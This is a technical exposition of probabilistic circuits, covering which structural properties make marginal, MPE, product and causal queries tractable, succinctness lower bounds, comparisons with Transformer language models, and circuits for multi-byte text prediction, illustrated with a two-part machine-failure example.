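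Evidence with probability zero is a problem only for conditional queries. Suppose the first part of a new machine never fails, and someone asks about the second part of a new machine whose first part has failed. The circuit correctly gives this evidence probability 0, so the conditional probability is 0/0, which is undefined. Rescaling the weights to get a conditional circuit requires the same division. A program has to report that the query has no answer under the model.

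### Complete subcircuits and the MPE

Choi and Darwiche explain why the MPE query needs determinism by breaking a circuit down into complete subcircuits. A complete subcircuit starts at the root and includes one child of every sum node it reaches and all the children of every product node it reaches. Its indicators form its term, and the product of its weights is its coefficient. In the machine circuit with both parts, choosing the old machine and two failures gives the term a₂, b₁, c₁ and the coefficient .9 × .2 × .2 = .036.

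Decomposability prevents a term from containing two values of the same variable, and smoothness prevents it from leaving a variable out, so every term is a complete assignment. Choi and Darwiche prove that, for any evidence, the circuit's output is the sum of the coefficients of the terms that match the evidence. This is a second proof that one pass gives any marginal. The proof holds even when an assignment has several subcircuits, because the pass adds them all up.

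Finding the MPE requires comparing assignments instead. Chan and Darwiche's 2006 algorithm replaces every addition in the circuit with a maximum. On the machine circuit, it compares .1 × .9 × .9 = .081 with .9 × .8 × .8 = .576 and returns .576. Retracing the choices that led to this value gives an old machine with two working parts. The algorithm is exact if the circuit is decomposable, smooth and deterministic. Determinism ensures that each assignment with positive probability has exactly one subcircuit with a non-zero coefficient, so the largest coefficient is also the largest probability.

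Darwiche's survey gives an example in which the MPE algorithm fails on a circuit that is decomposable and smooth but not deterministic. The circuit has two binary variables, and its best assignment has the value 78 (the values are not normalized to probabilities). Two subcircuits contribute 15 and 63 to this value. Evaluating the circuit at that assignment adds them and correctly returns 78, but the MPE algorithm compares them separately and returns 63.

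In that example, 63 still belongs to the best assignment, so only the value is wrong. The assignment can be wrong as well. Take the earlier case in which 40 per cent of machines are new and never fail, while old ones fail half the time:

.4 λ(a₁) λ(b₂) + .6 λ(a₂) [.5 λ(b₁) + .5 λ(b₂)]

A query about the age alone sets both indicators for B to 1. The new machine then has one subcircuit with coefficient .4, and the old machine has two with .3 each. The algorithm chooses "new" at .4, although "old" has probability .6, because it finds the most probable combination of an age and a hidden choice further down in the circuit.

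Poon and Domingos used this algorithm on sum-product networks, which need not be deterministic, without realizing that it was no longer exact. Later researchers noticed the error. A fast exact method for all such circuits is unlikely to exist, because Choi and Darwiche prove that the yes-or-no version of the MPE query is NP-complete for decomposable and smooth circuits. Their proof generalizes the example above. Setting variables' indicators to 1 sums them out and leaves the circuit decomposable and smooth. A fast MPE algorithm would therefore also find the most probable values of some variables with the rest summed out. But that problem is NP-complete even for naive Bayes networks, which have one parent and many children, like the machine network, and compile into small circuits.

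This looks paradoxical because, for Bayesian networks in general, marginals are at least as hard as the MPE. Choi and Darwiche explain that the hard computation happens during compilation. The finished circuit makes the answers to exponentially many marginal queries easy to retrieve, but not the answers to MPE queries. They also prove that a fast compiler could be used to find the MPE. If a compiled circuit lacks determinism, one can therefore rerun the compiler on the original model for each MPE query, but a circuit learned from data has no original model to compile.

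### When determinism depends on the inputs

Decomposability and smoothness depend only on each node's scope, the set of variables it is defined over. Determinism also depends on each node's support, the set of assignments to which it gives a positive value. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) therefore distinguishes scope properties from support properties.

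Fixed indicators can make a circuit compiled from a Bayesian network deterministic. In the machine circuit, one child of the root contains the age indicator λ(a₁) and the other contains λ(a₂), so at most one child is non-zero for any given machine, whatever the weights. Like the guarantee for marginals, the MPE guarantee therefore holds for every setting of the weights, as long as age is not treated as a hidden variable.

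When the inputs are trainable, determinism can depend on their parameters. Suppose a temperature reading replaces the age, and the root's two children contain bell curves centred on 40 and 60 degrees. A bell curve is positive everywhere, so both children are non-zero at every temperature and the circuit is not deterministic, however far apart training moves the curves. With uniform distributions, one from 30 up to but not including 50 degrees and one from 50 to 70, the circuit is deterministic. But if training raises the first upper limit to 55, the supports overlap and the MPE algorithm loses its guarantee.

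The same can happen with discrete variables. An input that gives probability 1 to a₁ and 0 to a₂ behaves like an indicator, but a single training step may change these numbers to .99 and .01, making the input positive for both ages. Marginals remain exact in all these cases. The MPE algorithm is guaranteed to be exact for any weights, but only if the inputs keep the supports of each sum node's children disjoint.

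### Products and queries in several steps

Some queries combine two circuits. For example, one circuit may give the probability of each pattern of machine failures, and another the cost of that pattern. Computing the expected cost requires multiplying the two circuits and summing the result over all variables.

Multiplying two sum nodes gives one term for each pair of children. If a pair consists of product nodes that split their variables in the same way, say N(A) M(B, C) and N′(A) M′(B, C), their product regroups as

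[N(A) N′(A)] × [M(B, C) M′(B, C)]

This is again decomposable, and the same step applies to each bracket. If one of the two splits off A and the other splits off B, they cannot be regrouped this way. Shen, Choi and Darwiche prove in *Tractable Operations for Arithmetic Circuits of Probabilistic Models* that multiplying two decomposable circuits is NP-hard if the product must also be decomposable. The problem remains NP-hard when both inputs and the product must also be deterministic. They also give an algorithm that multiplies two PSDDs sharing a vtree in time proportional to the product of their sizes.

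The product of two distributions generally needs rescaling. Multiplying (.1, .9) by (.2, .8) entry by entry gives (.02, .72), which adds up to .74, so the algorithm of Shen and colleagues returns the distribution (.027, .973) and the constant .74. They also use the algorithm to compile a model, turning each of its tables into a PSDD and multiplying the PSDDs. A single multiplication takes little computation, but a long series can still produce an exponentially large circuit.

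Shen and colleagues prove that PSDDs have no polynomial-time operation for summing out a variable, even though one pass through a PSDD computes any marginal probability. The pass only has to return a number, whereas summing out has to return another PSDD, which must be deterministic. Summing out can destroy determinism, as removing the age from the machine circuit did. A query with several steps therefore needs each step to preserve the properties that later steps require.

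*A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits*, by Wang, Mauá and colleagues, builds queries from three operations: combining values over some variables (by adding or maximizing, for instance), multiplying two functions, and applying a function such as a reciprocal to every value. For each operation, it proves which properties the input circuits need and which ones the output circuit keeps.

Finding the most probable values of a set of variables X, with the rest summed out, takes a sum followed by a maximum and requires X-determinism. This property means that two children of a sum node can never both be positive for the same values of X, whatever values the other variables take. Sum nodes that do not involve X are exempt. The machine circuit has this property for the age because its root separates new machines from old ones and its other sum nodes involve only the parts. In the example above,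 keeping the sums in the brackets and taking the maximum only at the root gives max(.4, .6 × (.5 + .5)) = .6, which correctly identifies "old" as the most probable age. The circuit lacks the property for the first part, which can work in both new and old machines.

Wang and colleagues list ordinary determinism as a further condition for this query because they start from a logical circuit with separate weights. If the circuit already represents probabilities, their rules do not require it, because summing out variables needs only decomposability and smoothness.

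Their analysis also corrected an earlier paper's claim that determinism was enough for a broad class of such two-step queries if the circuit also handled the variables in X before the others. They tested this claim on the formula "X and Y, or X and not Y". Two assignments satisfy it, and X is true in both. Counting over Y and then maximizing over X should give 2, but the earlier algorithm returns 1 because, as with the 63, it compares two quantities that it should add. Wang and colleagues also prove that the general problem remains #P-hard under the earlier paper's conditions.

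A single circuit cannot always serve every choice of X. Suppose a sum node is to separate its children both by age and by the state of the first part, as in

w₁ λ(a₁) λ(b₁) + w₂ λ(a₂) λ(b₂)

A new machine with a working first part then has probability zero, whatever the weights. Wang and Kwiatkowska prove a general version of this and warn that zeros introduced only to make queries fast can bias what the circuit learns.

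Causal questions can take several more steps. Suppose an owner wants to know how often machines would fail if all of them were serviced, but so far mostly old machines have been. If X is servicing, Y is failure and Z is age, the backdoor formula takes the failure rate of serviced machines at each age and averages it over the ages of all machines:

Σ_z p(z) p(y | x, z)

Computing this from a joint distribution takes sums, products and a reciprocal. Wang and Kwiatkowska gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for it on probabilistic circuits, which runs in quadratic time and requires structured decomposability as well as determinism for X and Z together. Wang and colleagues reduced the time to linear and removed the need for structured decomposability when the circuit is also deterministic for Z alone. The circuit evaluates the formula exactly, but none of its properties can establish the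 assumption that age is the only reason serviced machines differ from the rest.

The table lists properties that are sufficient for each query. Every row except the first also requires decomposability and smoothness. In the table, s is the size of a circuit.

| Query | Further properties | Time proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a complete assignment | none, not even decomposability or smoothness | s |
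| Marginal or conditional probability | none | s |
| Means and covariances | none | one pass with lists or tables of numbers |
| MPE | determinism | s |
| Product of two circuits | the same vtree | s₁ × s₂ |
| Expected value of a function given as a second circuit | the same vtree | s₁ × s₂ |
| Most probable values of X, with the rest summed out | X-determinism | s |
| Backdoor formula | determinism for Z, and for X and Z together | s |

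These properties restrict which distributions a small circuit can represent, so it makes sense to require only those that the intended queries need.

### Which properties are necessary, and how to check them

If a circuit is decomposable, has positive weights and has no part that is always zero, it must be smooth for an ordinary evaluation to give all marginals. Otherwise, a variable missing from one branch of a sum makes the evaluation count several assignments as one. These errors only lower the result, so they cannot cancel out. Smoothing takes little computation, so this rarely matters in practice.

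Decomposability is not strictly necessary. The product λ(b₁) × λ(b₁) violates it, yet always equals λ(b₁). Poon and Domingos allowed a weaker property, consistency, under which factors may share a variable as long as they do not require different values for it. According to Peharz, this gains little, since any smooth and consistent circuit has a decomposable equivalent that is larger by at most a factor proportional to the number of variables. If the requirement were dropped altogether, a fast algorithm for the marginals of all smooth circuits would solve a #P-complete problem, because every Bayesian network has a small, smooth circuit that simply multiplies its tables.

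Without determinism, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the MPE in every decomposable and smooth circuit unless P = NP. The MPE can still be easy to find in individual circuits. For example, when the machine's age is hidden, the most probable state is two working parts for both new and old machines, and therefore overall.

A shared vtree isn't necessary for multiplying circuits either. Wang and colleagues point out that some circuits can be rearranged to match each other, and that a deterministic circuit can be multiplied by itself in linear time even without structured decomposability. In a deterministic circuit, no two children of a sum node are positive on the same input, so all the mixed terms in the square are zero.

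Decomposability and smoothness are easy to check. One upward pass records each node's scope, and comparing the scopes of each node's children takes time at most proportional to the number of edges times the number of variables. Checking structured decomposability against a given vtree requires only one more comparison at each product node.

Determinism can be much harder to check. One assignment that makes two children of a sum node positive is enough to prove a violation, but finding one can be as hard as solving a logical formula. Suppose a formula requires many clauses to be true at once, each with three different variables, and every occurrence of a variable is given its own copy. One circuit multiplies the clauses together, with each clause written as a sum over the seven combinations of values that satisfy it. A second circuit is positive only when all copies of each original variable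 agree. Both circuits are small, decomposable, smooth and deterministic, but a sum node with these two circuits as its children is deterministic only if the original formula has no solution. A fast test for determinism would therefore decide whether any such formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

Testing a sum node for determinism becomes feasible for discrete variables if all its children follow the same vtree. One can multiply each pair of children and sum the product over all assignments, which gives zero exactly when the two are never positive together. Many compilers make the test unnecessary by building each sum node as a decision about one variable, with a different value of that variable in each branch. The indicators for those values then make the node deterministic, which is visible in the graph.

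## The price of tractable inference in circuit size

Every distribution over finitely many discrete variables can be written as a circuit with one term per complete assignment, like the network polynomial. This circuit is decomposable, smooth and deterministic, so requiring these properties doesn't exclude any distribution. As de Colnet and Mengel explain in *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits* (2021), classes of circuits with different properties differ only in the size of their smallest circuit for a given function.

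Some distributions, such as the one for the machine with thirty parts, have small circuits with all three properties. How restrictive a property is depends on which distributions no longer have small circuits when a modeler requires it.

### Expressive efficiency

Expressive efficiency, also called succinctness, compares classes of circuits by size. One class is at least as efficient as another if there is a polynomial p such that, for every circuit of size s in the second class, the first class has a circuit of size at most p(s) for the same function. Decomposable circuits with and without smoothness are equally efficient, because smoothing a decomposable circuit increases its size at most polynomially.

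An exponential separation between two classes requires a family of functions, one for each n, that have polynomial-size circuits in one class but whose smallest circuits in the other grow exponentially. Such a result describes growth, so it may not matter for small problems. For example, at n = 50, 2^(n/10) is only 32, while n² is 2,500. At n = 1,000, 2^(n/10) is about 10³⁰, while n² is a million.

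### What determinism costs

A well-known separation for determinism uses the Sauerhoff function, which takes an n-by-n grid of bits as input. The function is 1 if an odd number of rows have sums divisible by 3, if an odd number of columns do, or both.

A small circuit can test whether a grid is row-odd by reading the bits row by row. At each bit, it needs to track only the current row's sum so far modulo 3 and whether the number of qualifying rows so far is odd or even, which makes six cases. A second circuit does the same column by column. Joining the two with a sum node gives a decomposable circuit of size proportional to n². But this circuit is not deterministic, because some grids are both row-odd and column-odd. In a 2-by-2 grid with a single 1, for example, exactly one row and exactly one column add up to 0, so both children of the root are positive.

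The proof that every deterministic circuit for this function is large uses rectangles. When the bits are split into two groups of similar size, a rectangle is a set of grids formed by pairing every pattern from a chosen set for one group with every pattern from a chosen set for the other. Product nodes in a decomposable circuit produce such sets because their children share no variables. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) summarizes the two results behind the proof. Bova and colleagues showed that a deterministic, decomposable logical circuit of size s divides its satisfying assignments into at most s rectangles that do not overlap. Sauerhoff had shown that his function needs at least 2^(cn) such rectangles, for some constant c > 0. Without determinism, the rectangles may overlap, and far fewer are enough.

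De Colnet and Mengel carry results like this over from logical to probabilistic circuits. They replace additions with ORs, multiplications with ANDs and positive constants with 1. The resulting logical circuit has the same graph and properties, and it is true exactly where the original is positive. So if every deterministic logical circuit for a set of assignments is large, then so is every deterministic circuit with non-negative weights that is positive on exactly that set. This bound holds whatever those weights are, so training cannot avoid it. It also does not depend on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP.

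### What a single vtree costs

Structured decomposability requires large circuits for data whose variables group together differently from one sample to the next. For example, suppose a coin toss sets a switch that connects n² lamps in a square grid either by row or by column. A separate coin toss for each connected row or column then turns all its lamps on or all of them off.

A small circuit represents this distribution. Its root is a sum over the two positions of the switch. One branch multiplies n terms, one for each row, and each term adds the case "all on" to the case "all off". The other branch does the same for columns. For n = 90, the circuit has about 33,000 edges. It is decomposable, smooth and deterministic, but it does not follow a single vtree because its two branches group the lamps differently.

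Separation rank shows why every circuit with a single vtree is much larger. For two groups of variables U and W, the separation rank of a function f is the smallest number R for which

f(u, w) = g₁(u) h₁(w) + g₂(u) h₂(w) + … + g_R(u) h_R(w)

A rank of 1 means that f is a product of functions, one for each group. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* that if U consists of the variables below some branching point of the vtree, the rank cannot exceed the number of functions the circuit passes up from that point. A circuit for a function of rank R therefore needs at least R nodes there.

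Every vtree has a branching point with between one third and two thirds of the lamps below it. Let U be these lamps, and suppose first that the lamps are connected by row. A row entirely inside or entirely outside U leaves the rank unchanged. A row with lamps on both sides doubles it, because the two sides must agree on whether the row is on or off. The same holds for columns when the lamps are connected by column. If one row lies entirely inside U and another entirely outside it, every column has lamps on both sides, so the distribution for columns has rank 2ⁿ. Otherwise, at least a third of the rows have lamps on both sides, so the distribution for rows has rank at least 2^(n/3). Fixing the switch does not make a circuit larger, so a circuit with a single vtree needs at least 2^(n/3) nodes for the whole distribution, which is over a billion for n = 90.

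Zhao and colleagues use the same switch construction to prove a general theorem, but they assume that two functions with conflicting vtrees exist. Rows and columns are such a pair. De Colnet and Mengel had earlier proved exponential lower bounds for structured decomposability that hold even for circuits with negative constants, as long as the output is never negative. The lamp argument also allows negative weights, because the functions g and h in the definition of rank can take any sign.

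### Changing the vtree later

Multiplying two circuits efficiently normally requires a shared vtree. If they have different ones, it may help to rebuild one of the circuits. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that first converts the circuit into a tree-shaped Bayesian network. This network has one hidden variable for each branching point of the vtree, and the variable's values correspond to the product nodes there. For each branching point of the new vtree, the algorithm then looks for a few hidden variables that make the variables below that point independent of all the others. The new circuit needs a separate sum node for every combination of these hidden variables' values. Its size is O(n hᵐ), where n is the number of variables, h is the largest number of values of a hidden variable, and m is the largest number of hidden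 variables involved at one branching point and its children.

The exponent m can grow with n. When the lamps are connected by row, the original circuit is small, but a vtree that separates the left half of the grid from the right half splits every row. Any circuit for this vtree therefore needs at least 2ⁿ nodes, whichever algorithm builds it.

Some circuits over ordered variables, such as the words of a sentence, stay small when rebuilt. Zhang and colleagues call a circuit contiguous if the scope of every node is an unbroken stretch of the sequence. A hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state generates each observation and depends only on the state before it, has this property. Two of its hidden states are enough to separate any stretch from the rest, so m is 3 and the rebuilt circuit has size O(nh³). Multiplying such a model by any contiguous circuit therefore takes polynomial time,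 even if that circuit has no vtree. If neither circuit has this chain form but the vtree of one has depth proportional to log n, multiplication takes quasi-polynomial time, which is somewhat more than polynomial but much less than exponential.

The same method can make a circuit shallower, which helps on graphics processors because they evaluate all nodes at the same depth together. Zhang and colleagues reduce any structured-decomposable circuit to depth O(log n) with size O(nh³), whereas the best earlier size bound was O(n³h⁶). For n = 1,000 variables and h = 100 hidden values, ignoring constant factors, the new bound is 10⁹ and the earlier one is 10²¹.

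### Allowing a small error

A compiler might avoid exponential growth by producing a circuit that only approximates the target distribution. Leland and Choi study this approach, mainly using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Their results extend to a family of other measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual training objective.

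Their first result applies to any model with fast marginals, not only circuits. The proof starts with a logical formula over n variables and adds a variable Y. P is the uniform distribution over the assignments in which Y is true and the formula holds, plus one assignment in which Y is false and every other variable is true. If the formula has no solution, Y is true with probability 0. If it has k solutions, the probability is k/(k + 1), which is at least ½. A model within a distance of ¼ of P gives Y a probability below ¼ in the first case and above ¼ in the second, so computing one marginal reveals whether the formula has a solution, which makes finding such a model NP-hard.

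This shows that good approximations are hard to find, but not that a particular distribution lacks a small one. Their second result identifies a distribution that no small deterministic circuit approximates well, the equally weighted sum of the row and column circuits for the Sauerhoff function. A grid that is only row-odd or only column-odd has a probability of about 2^(−n²), a grid that is both has twice that, and all others have zero. Suppose a deterministic circuit is within a distance ε of this distribution. Leland and Choi prune away the assignments to which it gives a probability of less than about half of 2^(−n²), and turn the rest into a logical circuit. Each grid on which this logical circuit disagrees with the Sauerhoff function adds at least about half of 2^(−n²) to the total absolute difference between the two distributions. That total is less than 2ε, so the logical circuit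 is wrong on at most a fraction of about 4ε of all grids, which is less than a quarter if ε is just below 1/16. Sauerhoff's lower bound covers approximations with this many errors, so the circuit must still have size 2^Ω(n).

A KL divergence below 1/128 implies a total variation distance below 1/16, so training a small deterministic circuit on any amount of data cannot bring its KL divergence from this target below 1/128. The theorem does not cover larger errors.

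A small total variation distance also guarantees little about individual queries. If a double failure has probability .001 and the approximation gives it .002, the distance can be as small as .001, yet the answer is twice the true probability. Leland and Choi prove that the ratio of approximate to true probability can be arbitrarily large. Conditional probabilities given a rare event can be just as unreliable, even though the circuit computes them exactly.

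### Fast marginals without a small circuit

A modeler who needs only marginals can do without determinism and a vtree, but decomposability can also require larger circuits. Zhao and colleagues cite a result by Martens and Medabalimi that certain tractable distributions need exponentially large circuits if those circuits must be decomposable and smooth. In *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore consider a broader class of circuits, in which only the function at the root has to be multilinear and the nodes below it may multiply functions that share variables. Multilinearity at the root is enough for fast marginals. If p is a multilinear polynomial in n variables with values 0 and 1, the sum of p over all assignments is 2ⁿ p(½, …, ½), because the average of p over independent fair coin tosses equals p evaluated at the average of each toss,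 ½.

All the models with fast marginals that Broadrick and colleagues survey fit into this class, including the determinantal point process, a model of diverse sets of items for which no small decomposable circuit is known. But they prove that some functions with fast marginals have no small circuit in this class if FP ≠ #P, meaning that some counting problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. This assumption is weaker than P ≠ NP.

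The proof relies on the fact that these circuits can answer more than marginal queries. In the machine circuit, set the indicators for a failure of either part to a number t and all the others to 1. The output is

.1 (.1t + .9)² + .9 (.2t + .8)² = .657 + .306t + .037t²

The three coefficients are the probabilities of zero, one and two failures. With n parts, evaluating the circuit at n + 1 values of t determines all the coefficients. A function with a small circuit can therefore be summed quickly over the assignments with exactly k ones. Broadrick and colleagues construct a function whose marginals can be computed quickly but whose sums over these assignments cannot, so it has no small circuit.

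Gaussian elimination quickly counts the solutions of a system of linear equations modulo 2, even with some variables fixed. But counting the solutions with exactly k ones is #P-hard in general.

Fast answers do imply small circuits for a stronger type of query, one with virtual evidence. Virtual evidence is an uncertain observation that multiplies the probability of each value by a given factor. For example, a sensor might give a certain reading four times as often when a part has failed. A circuit handles this by setting the indicators for "failed" and "working" to 4 and 1 instead of 1 and 0. Broadrick and colleagues prove that if an idealized computer with exact real arithmetic can answer all such queries efficiently for a function, that function has small circuits in their class. More compact models with fast marginals may exist, but they could not also answer all virtual evidence queries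 efficiently.

### Negative weights and squares

Allowing subtraction can also make circuits smaller. The logical argument for determinism assumes that terms never cancel, but with negative weights they can. According to *A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025), Valiant showed in 1979 that a single subtraction can make circuits exponentially smaller, and later work refined this result for a subclass of decomposable circuits.

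Deterministic circuits gain nothing from negative constants, because at most one child of each sum node is non-zero on any input, so no terms can cancel. De Colnet and Mengel show that under determinism and certain further restrictions, circuits with and without negative constants are equally expressive. If the output is never negative, replacing every constant with its absolute value leaves the output unchanged.

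Where subtraction does help, it can break the more basic guarantee that outputs are never negative, as in the earlier circuit that returned −.05 for a failure. Checking that a circuit with arbitrary weights never returns a negative output is NP-hard, and Zuidberg Dos Martires concludes that learning such weights is practically infeasible unless the circuit's design rules out negative outputs.

Squaring a circuit's output rules out negative values. Let x be 1 if the first part fails and 0 if it works, and define y the same way for the second part. The function x + y − 1 equals −1 if both work, 0 if exactly one fails, and 1 if both fail. Its squares are 1, 0 and 1, and dividing them by their total of 2 gives a distribution in which the parts always work or fail together. With squaring, any weights, positive or negative, give a valid distribution unless the function is zero everywhere. But computing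 the total, or any marginal, means multiplying the circuit by itself, which in general needs structured decomposability and takes about s² steps instead of s for a circuit of size s. Deterministic circuits can be squared without structured decomposability or the extra steps, but squaring gives them no advantage.

Adding several squares that share a vtree gives a larger class, called PSD circuits or sums of compatible squares. These circuits need the same property. Zuidberg Dos Martires generalizes this class by putting a matrix at each node instead of a number. The matrices are positive semi-definite, the matrix counterpart of non-negative. For each input variable, the matrices of its possible values add up to the identity matrix, and each operation in the circuit turns identity matrices into an identity matrix. To sum out a variable, one puts the identity matrix in at its input, just as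 one sets indicators to 1 in an ordinary circuit. The total probability is therefore 1 by construction, and marginals stay tractable.

Diagonal matrices give ordinary structured-decomposable circuits, and matrices built from a single vector give PSD circuits. Zuidberg Dos Martires also defines a version that needs only decomposability and describes it as the first circuit model to combine this weaker requirement with subtraction. The drawback is that a matrix with k rows has k² entries, whereas an ordinary circuit stores only k numbers in its place.

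### A comparison with language models

Zhao and colleagues examine why circuits predict text less well than Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, and find two bottlenecks. One can compare the models directly because a circuit over a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) can predict the next token by computing a conditional probability.

The number of hidden states limits how many tokens a circuit can predict with high probability. A circuit with k hidden states at the next position predicts a weighted average of k fixed distributions over the vocabulary. For the average to give a token a probability above ½, at least one of these distributions must do so too, and each can do so for only one token. Across all contexts, a circuit with 128 states can therefore give a probability above ½ to at most 128 of the 50,257 tokens in a vocabulary. A Transformer instead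 computes an unrestricted score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, so it can make sharp predictions for many more tokens.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with hidden Markov models, a simple kind of circuit, and two-layer Transformers, training each with both kinds of output. Within each family, scores gave a lower loss than averages on all three datasets. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the hidden Markov model with scores came close to the Transformer, but a gap remained on a larger sample of Wikipedia text. The comparison between the two Transformers is cleaner because the ordinary hidden Markov model had about half as many parameters as its counterpart with scores. Scores have a drawback in a circuit, though, because the softmax breaks the structure of sums and products that makes arbitrary marginals tractable.

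The second bottleneck is the vtree. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for T tokens and at most d functions passed up from any branching point, some split of the tokens into two groups has a separation rank whose logarithm is Õ(T log d), where Õ ignores smaller logarithmic factors. For Transformers of width d and limited depth, they cite Õ(d log d). These bounds are of the same order if T and d are similar, and they conclude that circuits can match Transformers on suitable splits. But they prove only an upper bound for the circuit, which doesn't show that a circuit reaches such a rank.

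Which splits are suitable depends on the vtree. If it pairs neighboring tokens, the split into odd and even positions cuts through T/2 pairs, and each pair can multiply the rank by up to d. For a split at a single branching point, the rank is at most d. Their experiments with artificial sequences show the effect. In the "adjacent" data, every random token is immediately repeated, and in the "distant" data, the second half of the sequence repeats the first. The table shows the average loss per token, where lower is better:

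| Data | Circuit pairing neighbors | Circuit pairing distant copies | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Distant | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

The numbers are consistent with sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 512. Uniform guessing would then give a loss of ln 512 ≈ 6.24, and the best possible loss would be about 3.02, because nearly half of the predicted tokens are random. On this reading, the Transformer is optimal, a circuit with the right vtree comes close, and one with the wrong vtree does no better than guessing. To copy the first half of the sequence perfectly, the circuit that pairs neighbors would need to distinguish 512¹⁶ = 2¹⁴⁴ possible first halves at its top branching point.

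The evidence from real text is weaker. Zhao and colleagues also forced Transformers to use one of two fixed, tree-shaped attention patterns. On the Penn Treebank, this raised the loss from 3.818 to only 3.827 with one pattern and 3.871 with the other. The smaller increase is about as large as the variation between runs.

To go beyond a single vtree, they trained several circuits with different vtrees and joined them with a sum node, which gives a decomposable circuit without a common vtree. On a mixture of the two artificial datasets, the loss fell from 6.219 for the best single circuit to 5.431. On UD-ATIS, a set of questions about flights, it fell from 6.975 to 6.779, and on the Penn Treebank it stayed at 6.527. The loss on the artificial mixture is surprisingly high. Joining two circuits with equal weights at most halves the probability that the better one gives to a sequence, which adds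 at most ln 2 to the loss on that sequence, or about .02 per token. Joining the two well-matched circuits from the table should therefore give a loss of about 3.2, so the components in this experiment were probably much weaker.

These experiments provide little evidence about what decomposable circuits in general can achieve. They covered only combinations of a few complete circuits, each with its own fixed vtree, whereas a general decomposable circuit can vary its splits at every level. The circuits for real text were also small, with eight channels per node for the Penn Treebank and four for UD-ATIS. Zhao and colleagues consider the effective training of unstructured circuits an open problem.

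### Circuits inside a language model

A circuit can be useful for text without modeling whole documents. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (Grivas, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) uses small circuits to speed up language models that write text byte by byte, where a byte is roughly one letter. These models are slow because they need one pass through a large network for every byte. Predicting several bytes per pass is faster, but many existing methods treat these bytes as independent. If "Cape Town" and "Pretoria" are equally likely answers, independent predictions can produce "Cretoria".

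Grivas and colleagues replace the independent predictions with a circuit over the next 8 or 16 bytes. The language model computes new parameters for the circuit from the preceding text, but the circuit's structure is fixed and guarantees a valid distribution and fast sampling for every parameter setting. The original model then checks the drafted bytes and keeps only those that pass, so a circuit that is not expressive enough slows generation without reducing the quality of the text.

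The simplest of their circuits is a mixture of r components, each of which treats the bytes as independent. With r = 1, this is the old method. For EvaByte, a model with 6.5 billion parameters, and a window of eight bytes, they measured:

| Components r | Accepted bytes per cycle | Milliseconds per cycle | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.19 | 29.9 | 176.3 |
| 8 | 5.67 | 31.4 | 184.2 |
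| 32 | 5.88 | 31.4 | 191.0 |
| 128 | 6.02 | 33.7 | 182.3 |

More components always led to more accepted bytes, but beyond 32 the extra computation outweighed the gain. For windows of 16 bytes, deeper circuits did better. A hidden Markov model had the highest acceptance rates but was slow because it draws its hidden states one after another. A circuit shaped like a balanced binary tree had nearly as many bytes accepted and could draw many of them in parallel.

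With this tree and some retraining of the network's last layers, EvaByte generated text 5.15 times as fast as it did one byte at a time, and a byte-level version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters was 2.24 times as fast. Most of this speed-up comes from predicting several bytes at once. Both models were 1.17 times as fast as they were with the best independent predictions. When EvaByte was not retrained and always chose the most probable byte instead of sampling, independent predictions were faster than the more expressive circuits.

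Grivas and colleagues measured all this on English text, processing one request at a time. For ordinary language models, whose vocabularies are about a hundred times larger, they estimate that a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory could train mixtures of at most four components without further changes to the method.

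## Which input-output functions a compiled query can learn

Even a circuit of unlimited size can compute only certain functions of its evidence. This limit matters when someone trains a circuit for a single query, as in supervised learning. The evidence is then the input, the answer to the query is the output, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the outputs match the training examples. *On the Relative Expressiveness of Bayesian and Neural Networks* (Choi, Wang and Darwiche, 2018) compares the functions such a circuit can learn with those a neural network can learn.

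### Soft evidence as a numerical input

The comparison requires inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1, but a machine part has either failed or not. Choi and colleagues therefore use soft evidence, which is virtual evidence scaled so that the factors for a variable's values add up to 1. For a sensor reading that is four times as likely if the part has failed as if it works, the indicators for "failed" and "working" are .8 and .2 instead of 4 and 1. An input of 1 means the part has certainly failed, 0 that it certainly works, and ½ that the reading gives no evidence either way.

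Let x be the input for a failure of the first part and y the input for the second. The machine circuit then computes

.1 [.1x + .9(1 − x)] [.1y + .9(1 − y)] + .9 [.2x + .8(1 − x)] [.2y + .8(1 − y)]  
= .657 − .504x − .504y + .388xy

This is the probability of the two sensor readings, and it is multilinear in x and y. Other parameter values would change the four coefficients but could not produce a term such as x² or sin x. Choi and colleagues prove that in any Bayesian network, the joint probability of a query value and the evidence is multilinear in the inputs. This is because an input appears only once in each term of the network polynomial, either as x or as 1 − x.

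A conditional query divides one such function by another. The probability that the machine is new, given the two readings, is

(.081 − .072x − .072y + .064xy) / (.657 − .504x − .504y + .388xy)

With x = .8 and no information about the second part (y = ½), this equals .013/.157, or about .083. That is between the initial .10 and the .053 obtained when the first part is certain to have failed.

### What the form guarantees and what it excludes

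If one input x varies and the others stay fixed, every conditional query has the form (ax + b)/(cx + d). Its derivative is (ad − bc)/(cx + d)², whose sign does not depend on x. As long as the evidence has positive probability, the answer therefore cannot switch between rising and falling as x increases.

This makes the learned function easier to check. Its largest and smallest values must occur at corners, where every input is 0 or 1, so an engineer can find the range of possible answers by testing only the corners. In the example, the probability that the machine is new is highest (.123) when both parts work and lowest (.027) when both have failed. No combination of sensor readings can move it outside this range. Training can change the two limits, but they always occur at corners. With many inputs, there are too many corners to test one by one.

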